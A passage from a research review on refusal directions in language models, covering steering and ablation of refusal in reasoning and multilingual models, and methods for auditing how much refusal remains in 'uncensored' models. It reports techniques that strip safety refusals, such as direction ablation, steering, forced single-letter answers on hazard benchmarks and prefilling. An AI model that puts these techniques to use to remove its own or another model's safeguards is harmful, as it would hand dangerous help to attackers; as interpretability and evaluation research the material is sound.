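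Abbas and colleagues also describe the latent-trained model as more vulnerable to its own direction than the standard model, but the difference is only 3.5 points and the confidence intervals overlap.

They also found that the two largest components of the differences between harmful and harmless activations accounted for about 54 per cent of the variance in the standard model and 74 per cent in the latent-trained one. Most of the increase came from the second component, which grew from about 5 to 20 per cent. By this measure the differences were more two-dimensional in the latent-trained model, yet ablating a single direction worked at least as well there as in the standard model.

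### Decisions made during written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its final answer, so hundreds of tokens can separate the prompt from the refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, examined how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model against refusal on 100 harmful requests it had refused, and varied what happened to the chain of thought. Where they tried several layers, the table gives the best result.

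| Source of the steering direction | Chain of thought | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original | 0% |
| End of the prompt | Original | 39% |
| End of the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| End of the prompt | Removed | 70% |
| End of the prompt | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No steering | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering changes activations, but not the words the model has already written. If the original reasoning states that a request is illegal, attention to that statement can rebuild the refusal signal when the model begins its answer. When the model rewrites its reasoning under steering, the statement may never appear.

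A small example produces the same order of results. Suppose the prompt contributes a signal p, the written reasoning contributes a signal t, and the model refuses when p + t is greater than 1. For a harmful request, p and t are both 2. Steering lowers p to 0. With the original reasoning, the total is then 2 and the model still refuses. With the reasoning removed, the total is 0 and the model complies. If steering also changes the reasoning so that t becomes −1, the total is −1 and the model complies again. If the rewritten reasoning is kept but steering is turned off, p returns to 2 and the total is 1, which is on the threshold. With some variation between prompts, the model would then refuse about half of them.

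In this example, the two signals add up to one number, which could lie along a single direction when the answer begins. The results therefore show that refusal in this model has two sources, the activations and the text, but they don't show that there is a second refusal direction. If both sources fed one direction, we might expect steering along the direction taken from the end of the reasoning to work much better than it did. Perhaps that direction was a poor estimate, or the steering was too weak to outweigh the text.

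Yang and colleagues interpret the rise from 39 to 70 per cent as evidence that the chain of thought counteracts steering. However, they do not report compliance for the model with neither steering nor a chain of thought. Removing the reasoning could raise compliance by itself, since the model normally reasons before answering.

The judge's errors add some uncertainty. On 50 replies that people had labelled, it recognised 84 per cent of refusals. A search for stock phrases recognised only 36 per cent. The researchers had selected requests whose original replies the judge counted as refusals, so its errors could not raise the baseline above zero, but they could raise every other figure.

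In the same model, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (2025) identifies a "caution" direction in the activations during the chain of thought. This direction predicts whether the model will refuse, and ablating it increases compliance with harmful requests. Researchers can thus still find a single direction with a strong effect in a reasoning model if they look where the model decides whether to refuse.

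The larger model GPT-OSS-120B seems more complicated. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes one direction for harmfulness before any deliberation, another for whether the reasoning fits the prompt, and a third for refusal. The refusal direction separated the prompts best, but its causal effect was brittle, a mismatch also seen in the comparisons of probing and steering. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour more smoothly, though strong steering damaged the model's capabilities.

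*Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models* reports that larger Qwen3 models need more directions removed, and written reasoning may be one reason. Written reasoning cannot explain every refusal by a reasoning model, because the DeepSeek models that Cyberey and Evans tested usually refused political prompts without reasoning first.

### Directions in other languages

Chat models often refuse less reliably outside English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful prompts into 13 languages and found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9 per cent of the English prompts, 29.2 per cent of the Korean ones and 82.9 per cent of the Yoruba ones. Their experiments suggest that the languages share a refusal direction, so the gaps probably don't come from each language having its own.

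Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked almost as widely, and brought compliance close to or above 90 per cent in every language where the model had refused reliably. Yoruba was the partial exception. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57 to 87 per cent, but adding it lowered compliance only to 28 per cent, compared with zero in most other languages.

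Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer between languages to their refusal directions being nearly parallel. Translation alone could produce some of this similarity, because every language uses the same harmful and harmless prompts, and any difference in subject between the two sets carries over to all of them. The ablations are better evidence that the languages share a mechanism that controls refusal.

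The team attributes weaker refusal outside English to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts, but their separation score does not account for the differences between languages. The score was highest for English in all three models they measured. In two of them, however, it was higher for Yoruba than for German, even though the models refused far more reliably in German.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B in three languages with little training data. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

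| Direction ablated | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

High figures for Bashkir and Tajik mean little on their own, because the model refused so rarely in those languages to begin with. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the possible increase each ablation achieved:

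Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ablating the English direction gives a Δ of 0.81 on Bashkir prompts and 0.89 on Tajik ones, so it ended most of the model's few refusals in those languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction gives a Δ of −1.30 on Bashkir prompts, so the model refused more often than before.

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language, but the Tajik results are more mixed than this suggests. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7 to 71.9 per cent in Belarusian, a Δ of 0.63, and from 4.9 to 33.2 per cent in English. The ablation had no effect in Tajik itself, where the model refused only 8 per cent of the prompts.

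The success of the English direction suggests that refusals in all four languages depend on much the same signal, which is easier to measure in English. There are so few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik that contrasting harmful and harmless prompts gives little information about refusal, so the weak directions do not imply that these languages have their own refusal mechanism. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir and Tajik directions align best with English at layers other than the one used for the ablations.

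Translation quality is another confound. Ivanova used machine translation and checked it using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so the check is weakest for Bashkir. If the model misunderstands a badly translated request, an irrelevant reply counts as compliance.

*Minionese* extends the comparison to 18 languages and several directions. The researchers fitted a five-dimensional cone to activations and measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay along each of its basis directions. Only the first direction separated them well in both English and the other languages. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average separation along the first direction was 9.7 in English and 5.3 in the other languages, where the second direction's was −0.9. The researchers conclude that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional.

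Much of this result could follow from algebra alone, however many directions control refusal. The average activations for two sets of prompts differ only along the difference in means, so once the first basis direction points that way, little separation remains for the others to add. The fit also used stored activations, with no test of whether ablating the directions changed any replies, so these are not concept cones in Wollschläger and colleagues' sense.

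The study's classifiers could detect harmful prompts in most languages, including several in which the models often complied. In those languages, the signal was present but did not trigger refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers fell close to chance in the late layers. A model that barely represents a request as harmful has little to activate its refusal direction, so it may hardly ever refuse even if that direction is intact.

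## How to measure the refusal that is left

A developer who calls a modified model "fully uncensored" may mean only that it no longer refuses the prompts in some test set. Taken literally, the claim means that the model never refuses any request, in any language or under any system prompt, whether for safety or other reasons. Testing can't prove this, because there are always requests that nobody has tried, although a single refusal would disprove it. A test can put an upper limit on how often the model refuses a certain kind of request under stated conditions.

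To measure the refusal that is left, an auditor has to examine the modified model's replies. Evidence from inside the model may confirm that an edit removed a refusal direction, but backup features that become active only after an ablation could still produce refusals.

The claim also doesn't define what counts as an answer. Someone checking whether a model is uncensored wants to know if it declines requests, while someone assessing an open-weight release wants to know if it gives harmful help. A model that answers every dangerous question with nonsense never refuses but gives an attacker very little, so the two assessments need different labels for the same replies.

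### Labelling replies

Researchers label replies in four main ways. Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A refusal classifier is a language model trained or prompted to decide whether a reply declines the request. A harmfulness judge decides whether a reply contains harmful material, so it measures refusal only indirectly. People can also read and label the replies. The table shows how each method would probably label different replies to a harmful request.

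| Reply | Phrase matching | Refusal classifier | Harmfulness judge | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines with a stock phrase | Refusal | Refusal | Safe | Refusal |
| Avoids the request without declining it | Not a refusal | Either | Safe | Deflection |
| Apologises, then answers in full | Refusal | Usually not a refusal | Harmful | Answer |
| Incoherent text | Not a refusal | Usually not a refusal | Safe | Incoherent |
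| Confident but wrong, because the model lacks the knowledge | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Often harmful | Answer, unless the reader knows the subject |
| Vague and useless | Not a refusal | Either | Usually safe | Depends on the instructions |

Phrase matching counts most deflections, nonsense and useless answers as compliance, while a harmfulness judge counts most of them as safe. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported both kinds of score. But if a reply contains no refusal phrase and is also safe, the two scores cannot show which of these it is.

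Several studies have compared automatic labels with human ones. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, compared them on 200 replies from 32 models. Joad and colleagues compared them on replies to XSTest prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), one author labelled 100 replies, chosen mostly from types that judges were likely to get wrong. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which examines whether models help users get round unjust or absurd rules, tested a judge that sorts replies into help, deflection and outright refusal.

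The table gives the published figures. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Replies compared | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching (*A Blind Spot in Alignment*) | 200 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| Phrase matching (Joad and colleagues) | 401 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| WildGuard, a trained classifier (Joad and colleagues) | 401 | 96.3% | 0.93 |
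| Trained judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark (*A Blind Spot in Alignment*) | 200 | – | 0.80 |
| Two judges, where they agree (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*) | 89 | 91.0% | – |
| Three-way judge, against each of two reviewers (*Blind Refusal*) | 200 | – | 0.89 and 0.93 |

Errors in phrase matching matter most to an auditor because they make a model look less censored than it is. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, human readers found 94 refusals among the 200 replies. A list of 31 phrases caught 53 of these and missed 41, most of which declined in indirect language. It also wrongly flagged four answers as refusals. Phrase matching would therefore have put the refusal rate at 28.5 per cent instead of 47 per cent.

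Phrase matching did better on the XSTest replies, partly because the comparison left out the hardest cases. Joad and colleagues had three people label 450 replies and used only the 401 on which all three agreed. On the full 450, WildGuard agreed with the majority label 89.5 per cent of the time. These figures imply that it matched the majority on only about 17 of the 49 disputed replies. In one disputed reply, the model responded to a question about where to take a friend for dinner by asking what food the friend liked. In another, it said it could not give specific advice about bed bugs, then offered some general information. WildGuard labelled both as refusals. Models often reply in these ways when a request is incomplete or beyond their abilities, so WildGuard's error rate is probably higher for non-safety refusals than for safety ones.

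The two judges in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* also tended to overcount refusals. In seven of their eight errors, they marked a reply as declined when the person had read it as compliance. The 91 per cent figure excludes 11 replies on which the judges disagreed, but an auditor who has to label every reply cannot exclude such cases.

Judgements about harm seem less reliable than judgements about refusal. In *Blind Refusal*, the judge that sorted replies well found harm more often than the reviewers did, with a kappa of only 0.56 against one reviewer and 0.50 against the other. Adding a second automatic judge does not solve the problem. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports results from two automatic methods but treats their agreement only as supporting evidence, because the researchers had checked just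 one of them against people. They also warn that their 200 human labels are too few to estimate the judge's accuracy within each category.

When a method has known error rates, an auditor can correct for them. If the true refusal rate is p, the method recognises a share s of refusals, and it wrongly flags a share f of other replies, then on average

measured rate = s p + f (1 − p)

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, s was 53/94 and f was 4/106, which together reproduce the 28.5 per cent figure. A method with the same f would flag about four replies in 100 from a model that never refused, so someone should read every flagged reply before reporting it as a refusal.

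When a commercial model acts as the judge, its provider may block the request and return no label. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as judges, counts blocked requests separately from verdicts and malformed outputs. In an audit, the blocked replies are probably the most harmful ones, so leaving them out would overstate refusal. Suppose a judge marks 10 of 100 replies as refusals and returns no label for 20. The refusal rate is then between 10 and 30 per cent, but dropping the unlabelled replies would give a misleadingly exact 12.5 per cent.

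### When refusals turn into deflections

Khindkar and Povarova ablated the features in Gemma 2 9B linked to questions about the model itself, and the resulting drop in refusal was mostly a change in wording. They scored the replies to 20 such questions with a phrase-based classifier and with a language model that separated open refusals from deflections.

| Measure | Before ablation | After ablation |
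|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based classifier: refused | 100% | 35% |
| Judge: open refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Judge: deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Judge: neither | 0% | 10% |

According to the phrase-based classifier, the ablation ended about two thirds of the refusals, but according to the judge, the model still avoided 18 of the 20 questions, down from all 20. A separate rating of the model's compliance, from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.55.

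The phrase-based classifier also became less accurate after the ablation. It had flagged every refusal and deflection from the original model, but afterwards it flagged only seven replies, at most 39 per cent of the 18 refusals and deflections that the judge found. An intervention can remove the phrases that a detector looks for without removing the behaviour, so error rates measured on the original model may not hold for the modified one. The classifier and the judge differed less on harmful requests. After the corresponding ablation, the judge counted 70 per cent of replies as open refusals and 5 per cent as deflections, while the classifier counted 55 per cent as refusals.

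These figures are approximate. The unmodified model's replies to the same 20 questions split 65, 35 and 0 per cent in two sets of results and 60, 35 and 5 per cent in a third, so a difference of one reply means little. With two replies out of 20 labelled "neither", the true share of such replies could be from 1 to 32 per cent.

Some of the deflections may also have been honest answers. A model with no system prompt can truthfully say that it has no hidden instructions, and a judge might count that as a deflection. Auditors can reduce this ambiguity by asking questions whose correct answers they know, and by reporting refusals, deflections and answers separately.

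### Prompts and controls

Joad and colleagues sorted test prompts into four groups by whether a model should refuse them and whether the original model did. Each group can show something different about a modified model.

| Prompt | Original model refused | Original model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Should be refused | How much refusal the change removed | Whether the change added refusals |
| Harmless | Whether over-refusal fell | Whether the change added refusals or made answers worse |

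A test needs harmless prompts to detect over-refusal, and it needs prompts that the original model refused in order to detect whether any refusal has gone.

A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, so one reply is not enough to classify the prompt. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,668 questions, ten times each, and treated questions the model refused one to five times separately from those it never refused and those it refused more often. If a model refuses a prompt 30 per cent of the time, a single attempt misses the refusal 70 per cent of the time, while ten attempts all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time.

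Arditi and colleagues generated each reply by choosing the most probable token at every step. This makes the results repeatable but shows only one of the replies a user might get. They also cut replies off at 512 tokens, which is enough for an ordinary refusal but could hide one that comes after a long introduction or chain of thought.

The auditor should run the unmodified model on the same prompts as the modified one, under the same conditions and with the same judge, and run it again after sorting the prompts. Suppose the unmodified model has a 50% chance of refusing each prompt in a pool. If the auditor keeps only the prompts it refused on the first run, the unmodified model will refuse about half of them on a second run. A modified model that refused half of them would seem much less restricted when compared with the first run, even if the modification had done nothing.

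The test also has to cover non-safety refusals, since models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of some non-safety requests after researchers ablated a safety direction. Auditors should report these refusals separately and not treat them all as censorship, because some of the requests are impossible for the model. Political topics also need their own prompts, because a developer may remove political refusals and leave safety refusals alone, or the reverse.

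Capability tests help show whether a model has lost only its refusals or has been damaged more broadly. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the largest model in each of five families, scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points. Scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, changed by −0.7 to +1.5 points. All five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA. Losses this small on general tests make it unlikely that the models stopped refusing because they had become confused.

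General tests can miss damage to a model's knowledge of particular subjects. If a modified model gives useless answers to harmful chemistry questions, the most informative comparison is with its answers to harmless chemistry questions of similar difficulty. The model may lack the knowledge if those answers are also poor, but it may be withholding information if they are good.

An auditor should vary the system prompt, because Llama-2's default system prompt restored many refusals after the refusal direction was ablated. The auditor should also test several languages, because refusal rates differ widely between them, and have a competent speaker of each language check the translated prompts and the replies. Two system prompts, three languages and two answer formats already make 12 conditions, and a result in one may not hold in the others.

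### Answer format

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to score, but this format can hide refusal almost completely. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The researchers asked each question both in its original form, with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and as an open question without options.

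Llama refused open questions about 10 per cent of the time and Qwen about 1 per cent. When the models had to answer by choosing a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open attempts. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the others. A correct letter therefore shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that it would give the answer to an ordinary question.

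This effect comes from the instruction to give one letter, not from the options alone. The researchers tested this on 154 questions that Llama had refused in most open attempts but had answered correctly in letter form. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals and 1.7 per cent of its other replies. With the question and options but no instruction about the format, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05, while a sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Placing the instruction in the system prompt or the user's message made no difference, and three wordings gave similar results.

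The instruction may prevent refusals simply by ruling out any reply longer than a letter, but the researchers argue that it also stops the refusal signal from forming. In Llama, the activations for open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions called for a letter, the similarity was about 0.04, close to the value for harmless prompts. Ablating ten attention heads that promote the answer letters raised the probability of a refusal opening from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating random heads had almost no effect. This supports the researchers' explanation, but the probability was still low, and in Qwen the refusal opening did not return.

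An ordinary chat model could appear uncensored in a test of this kind. Testing the unmodified model as a control would reveal the mistake, because it would also refuse almost nothing.

Multiple-choice questions are still useful for measuring knowledge. If a model picks the right option much more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing but gives useless answers to the same questions in open form, lack of knowledge is probably not the reason. The comparison has two weaknesses. The model that Goel and colleagues described chose a wrong option when there was reason to suspect harm, and recognising a correct option takes less knowledge than explaining a procedure.

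### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model refuses a share p of some kind of request. The probability that n randomly chosen requests of that kind produce no refusals is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples this is close to 3/n.

| Prompts, with no refusals | 95% upper bound on the refusal rate |
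|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 440 | 0.7% |

If a model answers all 440 prompts in a test with ten prompts in each of 44 categories, the auditor can report that it refuses fewer than 0.7 per cent of requests drawn evenly from these categories. For any one category, the upper bound on the refusal rate is 26 per cent. A model that refuses a fifth of requests in one category and none in the others has an overall refusal rate of 0.45 per cent and about an 11 per cent chance of answering all 440 prompts. To lower the bound to 5 per cent in every category, the auditor would need 59 prompts in each, or 2,596 in all.

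Results by category are also harder to interpret when only some categories contain refusals. If the model refused 26 per cent of requests in each of the 44 categories, about two categories would still show no refusals by chance, and an auditor would be wrong to call those two uncensored. The upper bound on the refusal rate rises when refusals appear. Three refusals in 100 prompts give an upper bound of about 7.6 per cent.

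All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. If a set of 100 prompts consists of ten requests, each worded in ten ways, it may give little more information than ten prompts. The bound then lies between 3 and 26 per cent, depending on how similarly the model treats the wordings. Repeated replies to one prompt give a better estimate of how often the model refuses that prompt, but they don't count as additional prompts.

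The prompts must also represent the requests the claim is about. A bound from a public benchmark applies to requests like those in the benchmark, which may differ from what users ask. The bound can be wrong even for requests like those if the developer chose or adjusted the modification by testing it on the same prompts. New prompts written after the release by someone who did not work on the model avoid that problem.

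The bounds also assume that the judge detects every refusal. If it detects only a share s, the upper bound must be divided by s. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reports that phrase matching detects 56.4 per cent of refusals. At that rate, detecting no refusals on 100 prompts puts the upper bound at about 5.2 per cent, and detecting none on ten prompts puts it at about 46 per cent. The correction would be larger if the modification had also changed how the model words its refusals.

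### Finding topics that nobody thought to test

A fixed set of prompts covers only the topics its designers thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search, called refusal discovery, for other topics that a model refuses. The search relies on prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply or reasoning and the model continues it.

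The search begins with a general phrase about sensitive topics. The model continues a prefilled list of subjects it should avoid, and the software keeps the first ten and discards any it has already seen. The software then has the model write six requests about each new subject and submits them as ordinary prompts, without prefilling. If the model declines to write or answer at least half of them, the subject counts as refused and becomes a starting point for further searches. Testing the requests this way means the method does not rely on the model's description of what it refuses.

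The researchers tested the method on Tulu 3 8B, whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the search found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the stated recall of 0.83. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. The search found all 16 safety topics but only 14 of the 20 that involve incomplete, indeterminate, humanising or unsupported requests. Non-safety refusals are harder to find this way because they often depend on how a user phrases a request, which a list of topics does not capture.

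The search had a clearer advantage on DeepSeek-R1-70B. It found refusals that repeated direct questions about forbidden topics had not revealed, on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including protests and human rights. Like the DeepSeek models that Cyberey and Evans tested, this one often skips its reasoning before it refuses, but skipped reasoning is not a reliable sign of refusal. In a balanced set of 300 replies, the model skipped its reasoning in 96 per cent of refusals, but only 60 per cent of the replies with skipped reasoning were refusals. The others included short answers to harmless questions.

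A search like this can add to the list of known refusals but can't show that the list is complete. It can miss topics that the model refuses only some of the time. If the model refuses 30 per cent of requests about a topic, six attempts will produce at least three refusals only about a quarter of the time. The search also can't show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from other training data. Several commercial services don't allow prefilling, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it.

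Rager and colleagues also examined R1-1776, which Perplexity had made from DeepSeek-R1-70B and released as "decensored". Perplexity had tested it on a fixed set of prompts and found no political censorship. The researchers searched two versions for refused topics, one with 16 bits per parameter and one compressed to 8. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit version refused none. The 8-bit version also still refused incomplete requests and requests about fraud and weapons, so "decensored" could at most have described its treatment of politics.

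Perplexity's test may have missed the refusals mainly because the company ran it on a different version of the model from the one it served, though the researchers present this as a case where a search revealed what a fixed test had missed. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit version, while its public service ran the 8-bit one. The original test may therefore have been accurate for the version it covered, and the same prompts might have exposed the refusals if Perplexity had run them on the 8-bit version. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.
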